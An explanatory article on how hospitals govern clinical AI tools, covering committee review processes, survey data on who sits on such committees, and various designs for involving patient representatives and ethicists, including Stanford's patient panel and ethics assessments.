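# Patient representatives and ethicists on hospital AI governance committees

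## What a hospital AI governance committee is and who sits on it

An AI governance committee is a group within a hospital or health system that reviews, approves and monitors AI tools. These tools range from models that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis to programs that write up consultations or predict who will miss an appointment. The committees are fairly new, and most of their members are executives, clinicians and data specialists. Some hospitals have also added patients, ethicists or both, hoping they will notice problems that staff overlook. Whether they notice such problems, and whether hospitals then make different decisions, are empirical questions whose answers depend on what the committee does.

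### One tool from request to retirement

A deterioration alert, for example, uses data already in the electronic health record, such as pulse and blood pressure, to estimate the chance that a patient on an ordinary ward will soon become critically ill. If the estimate is above a set threshold, the software notifies a nurse or an emergency team. UW Health, the health system of the University of Wisconsin, uses a deterioration model, and *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (Liao, Adelaine and colleagues, 2022) describes the committee that oversees it. The paper sets out the process for tools in general rather than this model in particular, but the steps are specific enough to apply to an alert.

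Someone in the hospital who wants the alert answers basic questions about the model in the first part of an intake form. The Clinical AI and Predictive Analytics Committee then discusses the proposed use. If the members think it is worth pursuing, they set up an "algorithm sub-committee" for that one tool, with the clinicians, data scientists and IT staff who can answer the remaining questions. UW Health does not approve a model until the form is complete.

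Most of the review happens in the sub-committee. Its members test the model on UW Health's own data, using both past records and new patients, and check the results for the whole patient population and for particular demographic groups. They measure the alert's sensitivity (the share of deteriorating patients it catches), specificity (the share of stable patients for whom it stays silent) and positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are correct). They also consider how often the alert goes off, how many patients staff must evaluate to find one real case, and the total cost. Wherever possible, the alert must come with an intervention, because it helps patients only if staff act on it.

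The sub-committee takes its findings to the clinical bodies that must agree to a new protocol. For a deterioration alert, the protocol would set out who responds and what they do at the bedside. The sub-committee also reports to the main committee, which reports to the clinical and informatics leaders of the university and the health system. IT staff then move the model from a test environment into the live record system.

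The sub-committee keeps meeting after that, on a schedule that suits the tool, because a model that was well calibrated at launch can drift as patients and treatments change. UW Health has replaced some models with better versions and retired others that still worked well. One of the retired models predicted busy days in an emergency department so that managers could call in an extra physician. As average patient volumes grew, the hospital raised its daily staffing and no longer needed the predictions.

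When Liao and colleagues wrote their paper, the committee had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one "non-deployment", a model that the reviewers judged inadequate before it reached patients. The single refusal may mean that weak proposals are dropped at the first discussion, or that the committee seldom refuses anything. It is hard to tell which, because Liao and colleagues, who work at UW Health and its university, do not report how many requests went no further than the first part of the form.

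Other health systems follow similar stages but repeat them more often. *AI Governance in Health Systems* (Parker, Economou and Silcox, 2024) drew on a working group of six US health systems and on interviews with others. Some committees recommended a pilot, reassessed the tool afterwards and only then advised on wider use. When a committee advises against a tool that the leaders badly want, they may send it back with instructions to find a way to reduce the risk. Depending on the system, the final decision rests with whoever pays for the tool, the review group or the executives. A committee that can recommend but cannot approve, block or stop a tool is an advisory body, whatever it is called. Some "committees" were teams of one to three people, who sometimes relied on the developer's performance figures and learned how well the tool worked locally only from a pilot or after launch.

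### Why a hospital has to judge for itself

Each hospital repeats this work even when the vendor has already tested the product, partly because the share of alerts that are correct depends on how many patients deteriorate. Suppose, for illustration, that an alert catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate and wrongly flags 10% of those who do not. In a hospital where 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, it catches 40 of them and raises 95 false alarms, so about 30% of its alerts are correct. In a hospital where 20 of every 1,000 deteriorate, it catches 16 and raises 98 false alarms, so only 14% are correct. Nurses in the second hospital have much more reason to ignore the same alert.

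The 80% and 90% figures may not hold in other settings either. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used public set of medical images in which 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube. A model trained on those images can learn to spot the tube, and it will then do badly on untreated patients, for whom detection matters most. Hussein and colleagues add that many approved devices have not been validated on outside data.

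A regulator's review does not cover that last point. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market software that counts as a medical device. It does not assess whether a given ward has enough nurses to answer the alarms. Much hospital AI is also not a medical device. UW Health's committee, for example, covers predictions of length of stay and bed capacity, because these affect care, but not purely financial models. It may also exclude AI inside an FDA-approved device when the hospital cannot modify the model and its performance is already well known, as with software that reads retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease.

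Research review is also separate from AI governance. In the United States, an institutional review board must approve research on human subjects; other countries usually call this a research ethics committee. Its remit covers the people taking part in a study. A hospital that turns on a deterioration alert to improve ordinary care is generally not running a study, so the patients on the ward are not participants. At UW Health, the review board handles AI used for research, the governance committee handles AI used for care, and the two stay in contact so that one or the other covers every application.

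Evaluating AI tools locally costs money, and many hospitals have little to spend on it. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) reports interviews with 17 people who ran informatics, data or AI at 13 US teaching hospitals. Even in this group, one interviewee said the whole governance effort amounted to half a statistician's time plus some of their own and a colleague's. Several worried about smaller hospitals, which in their experience switch on whatever the vendor supplies. A hospital that cannot afford to test AI tools is unlikely to have a governance committee that a patient or an ethicist could join.

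### Patient representatives, lay members and ethicists

A patient representative is a current or former patient, or a family caregiver, who takes part in oversight because of that experience. A lay member offers an outside view rather than professional expertise, and need not be a patient. Research ethics committees can also include people from outside medicine. In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* (2026), a member of a Tanzanian committee lists priests and social workers among the colleagues who review AI studies alongside doctors and pharmacists. A priest on a hospital's committee may never have been a patient there, so the committee can have lay members but nobody who has received the hospital's care.

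An ethicist is a person trained to analyse moral questions in medicine or technology, often employed by the hospital or its university. Some hospitals also have an ethics subcommittee, which assesses a tool's ethical and social effects and reports to the main committee. If it is a staffed unit, it is usually called an ethics team. UW Health's algorithm sub-committees, by contrast, each deal with every aspect of one tool, including ethics. Hospitals use the word "ethics" loosely. UW Health's committee gets its ethics expertise from a law professor and from staff of the office for diversity, equity and inclusion, and it keeps "a line of communication" open with the hospital's bioethicists. Liao and colleagues count patients among the people the committee has to satisfy, but do not include them in the disciplines and roles they list for its members.

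The case for adding patient representatives and ethicists is that they change both what the committee notices and what it decides. One effect can occur without the other. A patient might point out something no one else had thought of, and the hospital might still deploy the tool unchanged.

The first part is plausible. In the arithmetic above, lowering the alert's threshold would catch more deteriorating patients but cause more false alarms, and nobody can work out from statistics alone how many false alarms are acceptable for each extra patient caught. A nurse who already gets too many alarms may well disagree on this with a man whose wife deteriorated overnight without anyone noticing. The measures on UW Health's list also don't cover what to tell a patient whose alert has just fired.

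But the interviews at the 13 teaching hospitals include a case that calls for caution about this claim. One hospital was considering a model that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that clinics could double-book those slots. The team looked at the model's variables, which included race and religion, but became alarmed when it asked who misses appointments. These were people who need a wheelchair or have no transport, and if they did manage to get there, they would find someone else in their slot, which would be worse for them than for other patients. A patient who depends on a wheelchair taxi might have seen this at once, but the hospital's own process caught the problem, and the person who described it worked on the technical side. Evidence for the claim therefore has to show that patients and ethicists raise good points that the staff would have missed.

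### Who has a seat

The best national figures cover committees but not their members. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a data brief from the US health department's technology policy office, analysed a survey that the American Hospital Association ran between April and September 2024. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 66% said a specific committee or task force was accountable for evaluating it, 60% named division or department leaders, 56% the committee for clinical decision support, and 55% a designated senior executive. Hospitals could give more than one answer, and 74% did.

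The 66% is a share of the 1,587 responding hospitals that used predictive AI, not of all hospitals. Since 71% of hospitals used it, a little under half of all hospitals would have such a committee, assuming that those without predictive AI had no committee for it. Of hospitals in a larger system, 86% had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. About half of the hospitals replied, typically through their chief information officer. Of the hospitals using predictive AI, 74% had checked at least some of their models for bias, and 57% had checked all or most of them.

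The American Hospital Association did not previously ask whether patients or ethicists sat on hospitals' AI committees, and it still does not in the form for its 2026 survey of hospital information technology (American Hospital Association, 2026). The association has added AI agents that carry out tasks on their own to the form's list of technologies. It also asks who is accountable for evaluating AI models, and hospitals can choose a senior executive, an AI committee, some other committee, department leaders, IT staff or none of these. A hospital with three patients on its AI committee would tick the same box as one with none.

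The nearest thing to a count of who sits on these committees comes from a much smaller survey, *Environment scan of generative AI infrastructure for clinical and translational science* (Idnay, Xu and colleagues, 2025). It covered only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. The survey went to leaders at 64 US institutions that receive a particular federal grant for medical research, and 36 gave complete answers in July and August 2024. Of those 36 institutions, 28 had a formal committee or task force to govern generative AI. Thirteen of the 36 reported that an ethicist was involved in decisions and 10 that an ethics committee was; 7 had neither, and 6 respondents did not know. Nearly two thirds therefore had some ethics input, though "involved" could mean anything from a vote on the committee to an occasional consultation.

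Senior leaders took part in decisions on generative AI, or in putting it to use, at 34 of the 36 institutions. Idnay and colleagues report that patients and community representatives were involved significantly less often, but they show the patient numbers only as bars on a chart. Their 2024 preprint has a supplementary table of statistical tests comparing each pair of groups. The p-values in it are consistent with 4 institutions (one in nine) involving patients and 6 (one in six) involving "patient and community representatives", which the questionnaire listed separately. These counts are back-calculated and do not appear in the preprint. They cannot be added together, since the same institution may have selected both options.

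Nurses were also significantly less involved than senior leaders, which suggests that low involvement was not limited to outsiders. People near the top of these institutions made the decisions about generative AI, and 22 of the 36 described the process as centralized. One respondent wrote that the committee "continues to evolve but includes clinical, EHR [electronic health record], and IT leadership."

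Idnay and colleagues also found that institutions without a formal committee involved no patients or community representatives. The sample is too small to show that having a committee leads institutions to involve patients. Of the 36 institutions, 28 had a committee and only 8 lacked one or were unsure. Four institutions involved patients, and if those 4 were chosen at random from the 36, all of them would have committees about one time in three.

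The survey has other limits as evidence about hospitals. Fifteen of the 36 respondents answered only for a research institution, and 21 answered for a research institution and its affiliated hospital. All of their institutions had federal research funding and very likely a bioethics department nearby, so a community hospital would probably report fewer ethicists. Three quarters were still experimenting with generative AI in the summer of 2024, and practice may have changed considerably since. There seems to be no newer count of patients or ethicists on these committees, either for hospitals in general or for teaching hospitals.

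The interviews at 13 teaching hospitals are even older, from October 2022 to January 2023, and are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers saved questions about inequity for the end to see whether interviewees would raise it unprompted. Interviewees at 9 of the hospitals mentioned concerns about equity or bias at some point, but only 4 hospitals made these concerns a priority in governing their models. Hospitals that took them seriously generally did so because an individual there cared about them. The researchers did not count committee members or interview patients. The finding still explains part of the appeal of a reserved seat, because a concern that depends on one interested employee is lost when that person leaves.

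### What the published advice asks for

Most people who write about AI governance in hospitals want broader committees than hospitals have. Hussein and colleagues reviewed 29 articles and guidelines from 2019 to 2024 and collected the recommendations that appeared in at least two of them. One was to form a governance committee of data scientists, developers, clinicians, ethical and legal experts, and patients or members of the group the tool is meant for, and to involve all of them from selection through monitoring. The Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, and The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, also recommend multidisciplinary teams in their joint guidance.

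*High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (2025) contains a similar list, but adds a lawyer and involves patients from the design stage onwards. *Rethinking expertise in artificial intelligence ethics for global health* (2025) makes the most radical proposal, which is to set up standing ethics councils in hospitals and health ministries. These councils would reserve seats for the people most affected by AI decisions, and would have the power to choose the measures of success and to pause or withdraw a tool. The paper also expresses caution about academics, and considers what such a council would be like if most of its members had been educated outside universities. Professional ethicists would presumably be a minority on it.

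These are recommendations, and agreement among them is not evidence that broader committees decide better. The recommended membership also tends to narrow when someone tries to make it practical. Hussein and colleagues went on to build a five-level scale on which a hospital can rate its own AI governance. Level 2, which they call the ideal minimum for a hospital with AI in use, asks for a committee with clinical and IT members. A dedicated AI ethics committee appears at level 4, the target for major academic centers. The table that defines the levels doesn't require a patient at any level, even though the same review found patients among the recommended members.

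The scale is meant for hospitals with few resources as well as rich ones, which probably explains some of this. The rest may be due to difficulties that health systems described to Parker and colleagues when they did want patients involved. Letting someone who is not an employee see the full review of a tool raised legal and logistical problems. It was also hard to find patients with the relevant knowledge, or the time to teach others enough about AI to take an informed part. In the meantime, some systems had brought in ethics professionals who know the research on patients' opinions. Others took questions to an existing patient committee, such as a patient and family advisory council, the standing group of patients and relatives that advises a hospital on its services in general. Stanford has used a patient panel. Parker and colleagues had no best practice to offer, because patients have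 traditionally had no part in choosing a hospital's technology.

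## Ways of giving patients a part in AI oversight

Health systems can address these difficulties in several ways. They can give patients a seat on the committee that decides, train a standing panel of patients in AI and consult it about each tool, or set up an advisory board to which project teams present their plans. They can also take questions to an existing patient and family advisory council, or put patients on the committee that controls access to medical records. Or they can hold a one-off citizens' jury, in which a few dozen members of the public hear from experts, discuss a question and report their conclusions.

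*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* (2026), a paper on how health systems put clinical AI into use, distinguishes patients who help decide what a system is for from those who help oversee it in operation. Most published guidance is about the first role, in design. The paper argues that inviting patients into oversight achieves little unless some part of the organisation has the job of receiving their views and acting on them.

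### A seat on the deciding committee

A patient with a seat on the main AI committee could read the same papers as the executives, hear the same arguments and object before the committee decides. No hospital appears to have published rules that give a patient a vote on such a committee, though some may do so without publishing it. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, describe patients as "largely excluded" from AI governance in US healthcare organisations.

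Even a patient with a vote might have less influence than expected. At UW Health, specialist sub-committees do most of the review, so a patient who sat only on the main committee would miss much of the discussion that affects bedside care, such as how often an alert should go off.

Patients already sit on other senior hospital committees. *Evaluation of the Implementation and Contribution of Patient Partners* (2026) examines a steering committee at a university hospital in Quebec. It lists five factors that patients' influence depended on in earlier research: clear roles, access to information, representativeness, decision-making authority, and colleagues willing to include them. Giving patients a vote provides decision-making authority but not the other four.

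### Stanford's Patient Partner Panel

Stanford Health Care consults a trained panel of patients and relatives before its committee decides on an AI tool. The panel belongs to the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI), whose ethics team assesses tools that staff propose for Stanford's hospitals and clinics. The lab recruited the members from the Patient and Family Partnership Program, whose participants already volunteered at the hospital. Recruiting this way is presumably quick and finds people who know the hospital well, but they may differ from patients who never volunteer.

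Published figures for the panel's size differ. HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* lists 10 members, who joined in the fall of 2024. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance*, a summary of the editorial by Mello and colleagues, gives 14 recruits. Some members may have left, or one of the figures may be out of date. One account says the focus groups meet "every couple of months" and the other says monthly, but they could both be right. If four of ten members meet each month, each member attends about once every ten or eleven weeks.

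Some members have had long careers in computer science, and others had never studied AI. All received in-person training in AI fundamentals and can go to AI events at Stanford to learn more. The lab calls them volunteers but pays them for their time.

The panel's work on a tool begins with a plain-English explainer from the ethics team. It covers what the tool does, why its proposers think it is worthwhile, what is known about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff. For the deterioration alert, an explainer might include how often the software would call a nurse unnecessarily. Members depend heavily on this document. If the ethics team omits something or doesn't know it, members may have no reason to ask about it.

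Four members then join a moderator from the lab on a Zoom call and think aloud about what could go wrong ethically and what they would want done about it. HEAL-AI's *Our Process* gives two examples of questions the lab wants to ask patients instead of assuming the answers: whether they want to give consent, and how a predictive tool should balance false positives against false negatives. Four people cannot settle that balance for a whole hospital, but their answers give the committee patients' views to consider alongside the staff's.

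The ethics team analyses the transcript and its interviews with developers and clinicians, then drafts a report. Every panel member, including those who were not on the call, may review the draft and suggest revisions. This is a useful check because the hospital's leaders receive the patients' views in the ethicists' words. A group of AI ethics experts also reviews the draft. The final report goes to the team that proposed the tool and to the Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether to go ahead. Patients give their views after someone has designed or chosen the tool, but normally before the hospital commits to using it.

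The lab aims to finish the whole assessment in 30 days, so the patients' part has to be fast. Mello and colleagues report that the panel gives useful advice "without compromising the timeliness of assessments." They know the panel firsthand, but they also have a stake in it. According to Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford's Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care*, two of the editorial's authors run the panel and the other two are patients who sit on it.

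A hospital that wanted to copy the panel would need money and would have to develop some of the materials itself. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a US research funder, awarded the Stanford team $1 million, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process*. The panel costs only part of that sum, because the award also pays for a playbook for other hospitals and for software that simulates how a tool would affect different groups of patients. The lab has put sample reports and several templates online for other hospitals to use, but HEAL-AI's *Resources* still lists the moderator's guide for the patient focus groups as "coming soon."

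### Mayo Clinic's advisory board

*Toward Safe and Ethical Implementation of Health Care Artificial Intelligence* (Stroud, Anzabi and colleagues, 2024) describes Mayo Clinic's Health Data and Technology Advisory Board, a standing group of patients and community members who advise the institution's leaders on AI and digital health. The members have varied experience of health care and technology. A researcher, clinician or administrator presents a specific project to them in person, and they respond with their impressions and concerns.

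When project teams present to the board, patients deal directly with the people behind a tool, whereas at Stanford an ethicist carries messages between them. A team that hears an objection in the room can also change its plan the next day, without waiting for a report. However, the team presenting the project also wants it to succeed. Stroud and colleagues write that staff "can" present to the board, which suggests that a team with an awkward project could stay away. Stanford, by contrast, requires a formal review of proposed AI tools, and its ethics team writes the explainer.

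The board has partly made up for this by developing an evaluation framework, a set of key areas to consider when judging an AI project from the point of view of patients and the community. Members can use it to ask every team about the same things, whatever the team's slides emphasise. A team could also prepare for those questions while it still has time to change the design. How much the framework adds is hard to judge, because Stroud and colleagues do not list the areas. If they are accuracy, bias and privacy, the board is repeating what expert reviewers already ask. The framework would add more if it covered questions such as who explains an alert to a frightened family.

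Stroud and colleagues, who work at Mayo Clinic, also do not describe how the board's members are recruited, trained or paid, or give an example of a project that changed after a presentation. They call the board one center's effort, not a best practice.

Experts at Mayo Clinic sit on bodies separate from the patients' board. One, with members from medicine, data science, biomedical ethics and implementation science, assesses whether a tool is suitable for clinical use. It tests the algorithm's performance and studies whether the intended users want the tool. The higher-level Biomedical Ethics and AI Advisory Council writes policy and considers risks to the institution's reputation. Stroud and colleagues describe no formal route from the patients' board to either body. A patient's concern may well reach them, since some of the same staff are probably involved, but someone would have to pass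 it on.

HDR UK, a British health data research institute, asks the public members of its advisory board for "constructive challenge" to its strategy and tells them that the board has no regulatory or executive powers (*Public Advisory Board*, 2025). Members who know these limits from the start are less likely to feel misled later.

### Groups the hospital already has

Using an existing patient and family advisory council is cheaper, since the hospital has already recruited the members and arranged the meetings. Mayo Clinic has several, and its *Community Advisory Boards* lists one for cardiovascular patients and one for the transplant center. Members of a transplant council would know a good deal about the ward where a new alert will be used, but usually much less about AI, and they would have to discuss it alongside other topics such as visiting hours and discharge letters.

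A council can raise a subject that nobody has brought to it. *Patients' roles in governance of learning*, a study of 16 health systems that use data from their own care to improve it, quotes a patient whose group looked up how another health system had got its staff to wash their hands. The group wrote to the nursing leadership and the hospital's president. According to the patient, hand-washing at the hospital then stayed at 99% for seven months, though other things may have contributed. A panel that only responds to proposals has no obvious way to start a campaign like this, for example against an AI tool that the hospital switched on years ago.

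In the same study, an employee of one health system explained that staff invite 8 to 12 people with the relevant condition, or from the relevant community, to advise on the design of a research project. This method would suit an AI tool for a small group of patients, such as people on dialysis, who might have nobody on a general panel.

Mayo Clinic also has the Mayo Clinic Opinion Panel, which is meant to be a large sample of patients who agree to give periodic feedback on specific uses of AI. Members must be adults and proficient in English. A survey like this can show how common a worry is, which a focus group of four cannot, but respondents do not get to question a developer or hear one another's reasons.

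### Patients on data access committees

A data access committee decides who may use patient records and for what purpose. Developers need records to train a model, so the committee can learn about a tool before it is built. Patients have sat on some of these committees in Britain for years, and they often share in the decisions.

The AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare is a London consortium that develops and deploys medical AI. King's College London's *Securing patient data in large-scale AI healthcare development* (2026) reports that the centre and its partners launched a platform in February 2026 that gives developers secure access to patient data from several institutions. The centre's Data Allocation Committee reviews all requests to use the centre's anonymised database, along with the planned analyses. The committee has "strong patient and public representation," according to the Health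 Research Authority's *AI Centre for Value Based Healthcare Anonymised Database 2025 Renewal*.

Two patient members of the committee, Stephen and Clive, and the centre's ethics and governance lead, Robin, describe their work in a guest article for Understanding Patient Data, a British organisation. Patients sit on the committee with clinicians, scientists and data protection experts. In four years, the three have reviewed infrastructure plans, contracts and many development projects, and have written guidance for AI developers.

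Much of the article is about making it possible for patients to speak. The patient members meet Robin privately for debriefs, where they go over anything unclear and talk frankly about the meetings. Robin then follows up the actions and, if a member prefers, raises their point at the next executive meeting without naming them. This protects a patient who is nervous about contradicting a consultant, although in a small group the others may guess who raised it. The three also give much of the credit to the chair, who plans and runs meetings so that patients feel able to challenge professionals.

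They advise projects to include patients' costs in the funding plan from the start. A project that cannot pay for time, travel and childcare, they write, usually excludes a large part of the population. They do not give the committee's own payment rates or say how many patients sit on it, how the centre recruited them or whether they vote. To find out how much power patients have in any setting, they suggest asking who has the final say and whether that matches what the patients were told. Stephen applies a similar test to patient involvement in developers' proposals: if it was meaningful, something changed after the conversation.

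Iqbal, Moniz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the implementation of a data trust committee*, studied a similar committee from the outside. At a London teaching hospital, a committee of patients and staff approves or declines requests for anonymised data. Between April and June 2023, when the committee was about a year old, the team interviewed eight members, three people who helped run it and two researchers who had applied to it. Many members had been unsure of their role at first, and they wrote the terms of reference together in the first couple of meetings. They praised the chair and valued getting the papers several days ahead.

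The applicants' views were more mixed. One called the process the most straightforward they had used, while the other found it slow because another office still had to approve the project afterwards. Applicants also worried that funding or contracts might run out while they waited for a monthly meeting. The study included only two applicants, so it can't show how common either experience was. The members reported that they sometimes lacked the expertise to approve an application.

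Iqbal and colleagues argue that lay members should not judge the technical quality of research, and that their training should concentrate on ethical review and on whether an applicant has involved patients properly. Stanford teaches its panel the fundamentals of AI, but it too asks members about their ethical concerns and preferences rather than the statistics. Patients need to know what a false positive is to say how many are tolerable, but it's less clear that they need to know how the model was trained.

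The nearest thing to a patient veto is at Barts Health, a group of hospitals in east London. Its *Data Access Committee (DAC) Terms of Reference* (2024) cover "large-scale or algorithmic use of patient data" for research, clinical or commercial purposes. Two of the 14 regular members are public contributors, who need not be patients. The committee cancels its meeting if neither can come. It judges a project's feasibility by simple majority, but final approval needs more than half the members, "including both public representatives." On a plain reading, either of them can stop a project by withholding approval, though the phrase might mean only that both have to take part.

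Members get the papers at least seven days before a one-hour monthly meeting, where applicants may present a single slide. Rejected applicants can appeal to the board of the precision medicine programme. The committee reviews the use of data, so it could block a project that needs Barts records to develop a deterioration alert. Whether it would also review a finished alert that the hospital bought from a vendor depends on how Barts interprets "algorithmic use."

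### Citizens' juries

The organisers of a citizens' jury choose members of the general public to resemble the population. Ipsos MORI's *Discover-NOW Citizens Advisory Group* (2021) reports on a short version of the method. The research company recruited about 40 people to reflect the population of North West London and held two three-hour online workshops in April 2021, where participants listened to experts and talked in moderated groups. They discussed how to distribute any future surplus from the use of local health data, rather than an AI tool. The format suits such questions because they are about what is fair and the answer can apply to many projects.

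Large-scale public deliberation is expensive. England's health service set aside £1.5 million for public engagement on health data up to March 2025, according to NHS England's *Large-scale public engagement* (2024). A single citizens' jury would cost far less than that national programme, but a hospital could hardly convene one for every AI tool.

The table compares the six designs. Few of these bodies publish their costs, so the cost ratings are estimates based on the staff time and payments each would need.

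| Design | When patients take part | Depth | Cost | Closeness to the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat on the main AI committee | When the committee discusses a tool | Full papers, but specialists may do the detailed work elsewhere | Low | Closest, if the patient can vote |
| Standing trained panel (Stanford) | After a proposal and normally before approval | Training, an explainer, a group discussion and a draft report on each tool | High | One step away, through the ethics report |
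| Advisory board (Mayo Clinic) | When a project team presents | Direct discussion with the team, guided by the board's framework | Medium | Advice to leaders and project teams |
| Patient and family advisory council | When AI is on the agenda | Good knowledge of services, usually little of AI | Lowest | Often distant from the AI committee |
| Data access committee (London) | Before a developer gets the data | Detailed on the use of data, less so on bedside use | Low to medium | Members often share in the decision |
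| Citizens' jury | Once, usually on a general question | Hours or days of discussion, then the group disbands | High | Furthest, through a published report |

A deterioration alert could in principle pass through all six designs. A jury might discuss whether companies should profit from ward records, and a data access committee might decide whether one company gets them. Years later, Stanford's panel or Mayo Clinic's board could consider whether the finished alert should wake patients at night. A hospital that uses only one design will hear from patients on only some of these questions.

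### A proposal to combine them

In *Public governance of medical artificial intelligence research in the UK* (2022), McKay, Williams and colleagues propose linking three kinds of body: citizen forums, including juries; patient and public involvement groups, which advise on research long term; and data access committees. They judge each by whether it includes a broad range of people, whether those people know enough to discuss AI, and whether they can influence the outcome.

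Citizen forums do well on inclusion because organisers can select a cross-section of the public. But they usually meet for a week at most and then disband, so members cannot learn from how earlier decisions turned out. They also have little influence. McKay and colleagues quote a review of juries on health policy that found decision-making bodies had considered few of the juries' rulings.

Involvement groups last longer, and their members get to know the subject and the people in charge. But members are disproportionately white, older, middle class and well educated, and organisers may mistake patients' interests for those of the wider public. For example, someone with a rare disease may reasonably want more data sharing than their neighbours do.

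Data access committees have the most power but generally only one or two lay members. McKay and colleagues add that a committee may prefer lay people who are comfortable with data and AI. Such members make discussion better informed, but they are presumably less like most patients.

Under the proposal, the forum becomes a standing body that debates how AI researchers should use medical data and reviews the results of past decisions. It passes its conclusions to an involvement group, which turns them into advice that would work in the health service. The lay members of the data access committee must then argue for that advice. If the committee is unsure about, for example, a company's request for ward records, it can ask the involvement group to plan a forum on the subject. Anyone who departs from the forum's view must openly give reasons, and the data access committee still makes the final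 decision.

The plan answers some of the criticisms better than others. A standing forum would have time to learn and an official way to pass its conclusions to the people who decide. But the rest of the committee could still outvote the two lay members arguing for the public's view, unless they had something like the Barts rule. McKay and colleagues acknowledge that forums are costly, and suggest a national panel that research projects could pay to use. They offer the model as an invitation and report no trial of it.

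The process, which uses a forum and a data access committee, was designed for research that trains AI on medical databases. A hospital could adapt it by replacing the data access committee with its AI governance committee. The forum would settle general policy, such as when to tell patients about AI, well before the committee considered any particular tool. The last step would then depend on lay members of the AI committee to argue the public's case, and few hospitals seem to have lay members on these committees.

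## How an ethics team assesses a proposed AI tool

At Stanford Health Care, HEAL-AI's ethics team includes patients' views of a proposed AI tool in its report to the committee that decides on it. The team's work is one part of a longer review, which Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024) describe in detail in *Standing on FURM ground*. In the first stage, reviewers ask what problem the tool would solve and whether solving it is worth the money and the risk. The second stage covers installing the tool, and the third covers planning how to measure its effects. The ethics assessment is part of the first stage, alongside a financial projection and a computer simulation of how the tool would work with the staff available. The reviewers can therefore object before anyone has built a model, although most of the tools they review already exist.

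### From the intake interview to the report

The ethics team starts with an intake interview, asking the proposers how the tool works and where it would fit into clinical work. For a deterioration alert, the team would ask who gets the alarm, what that person must do, and what happens if they are busy with someone else. HEAL-AI does not expect its staff to know much about machine learning techniques. Stanford's data scientists explain the model to them, and clinical quality leaders explain the workflow.

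The team then interviews the proposers (the tool's developers and the clinicians planning its introduction), staff who would use the tool or already do in a pilot, and patients. The interviewer has a list of topics, such as privacy, cost, bias and consent, but can follow up on anything unexpected. Callahan and colleagues arrange the questions under seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and autonomy. Their sample questions include whether the proposers' assumptions about how clinicians will respond to the model are realistic, whether staff can switch the model off, and what patients should hear about its use in their care.

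The lab speaks to 8 to 10 people about each tool, a number chosen to get a range of views while still working fast. An even split would give about three from each group. If the four patients in a focus group count towards the total, only four to six interviews remain for everyone who built the tool or will use it. Three nurses cannot show how common an opinion is on the wards, and possibly none of them works nights. But the lab mainly needs to find out which problems exist, and a few people may be enough for that if it picks people likely to disagree.

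After a focus group with members of Stanford's standing patient panel, the team analyses the transcripts by theme. A researcher labels each passage, groups similar labels and compares what different people said under each heading. For example, a nurse's remark about ignoring a screen that gives too many alarms and a developer's remark about never missing a case would both come under the number of alarms, which makes the difference between them easy to see.

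The ethics experts review the draft to check whether it leaves out any issues and whether its recommendations are strong enough. The recommendations cover matters such as how to monitor a tool's safety and whether to tell patients about it, according to *Making AI Work for Health Care* (2024), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI.

HEAL-AI describes its approach as coaching. It gives proposers direct feedback to help them make the strongest possible case for their tool. People probably talk more freely to a coach than to an inspector, but an ethics team that has spent a month improving someone's case may find it hard to conclude that the case is still poor. But the lab says it sometimes helps Stanford turn tools down because the risks seem to outweigh the benefits or the benefits are too small to justify the cost.

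The process also has to be practical. Michelle Mello, the law professor who created it with the anesthesiologist and bioethics researcher Danton Char, told Stanford HAI that if a process is unworkable, people are "just not going to do it." The full first-stage review takes longer than the lab's 30 days. Callahan and colleagues planned to complete one assessment a month, with two under way at any time, so each would take about two months.

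Ethicists in Munich work much more slowly and from within the development team. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche et al., 2024) describes seven health AI projects in which an ethicist or social scientist joined the team, attended its regular meetings and, where possible, worked in the same building. They can question a design choice in the week the engineers make it. However, this requires a trained researcher for the length of the project, and it doesn't help a hospital that is buying a finished product. An embedded ethicist may also come to see the project as their own.

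### Looking for value collisions

The lab pays particular attention to value collisions, the points on which developers, clinicians and patients want a decision about a tool made differently. Char explains why in *Development of a Method for Identifying Ethical Considerations Arising from Healthcare AI*. Making an AI tool involves a series of decisions, such as what it should predict, who should see the prediction and what they should do about it. Each group would make those decisions according to its own values and goals. The ethicists look first at the decisions the groups would make differently, because ethical problems are most likely to emerge there.

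Interviews have a practical advantage over a list of principles because they show which questions people care about in a particular case. Every tool raises some question of fairness and some question of responsibility, and a small team with only a month cannot pursue them all. Interviews also let the team start without agreeing on a moral theory.

Char's main example is a model that predicts which patients are likely to die, so that doctors can start advance care planning, which means discussing what treatment patients would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers interviewed 17 designers, clinicians, administrators and patients, and found five value collisions, including one over who should receive the prediction and another over using it for other purposes. One interviewee recalled with disgust that people had asked whether the model could identify patients with 24 hours or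 less to live. The hospital could then keep those patients under "observation" and never formally admit them, so their deaths would not count in its figures.

No accuracy test would have detected this misuse, and a more accurate model would have made it easier. In response, the designers clarified that they had evaluated the prediction only for care planning, and looked at other ways to introduce it into clinical work. This story seems to have come from a member of staff, though, so it is better evidence for interviewing people privately than for interviewing patients.

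Interviews can also reveal that nobody needs the tool. When Char's colleagues asked about software for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, they found no clear use for it at Stanford, which has no dedicated team for that emergency. Doctors had different difficulties with the condition, and no department would have been responsible for the tool.

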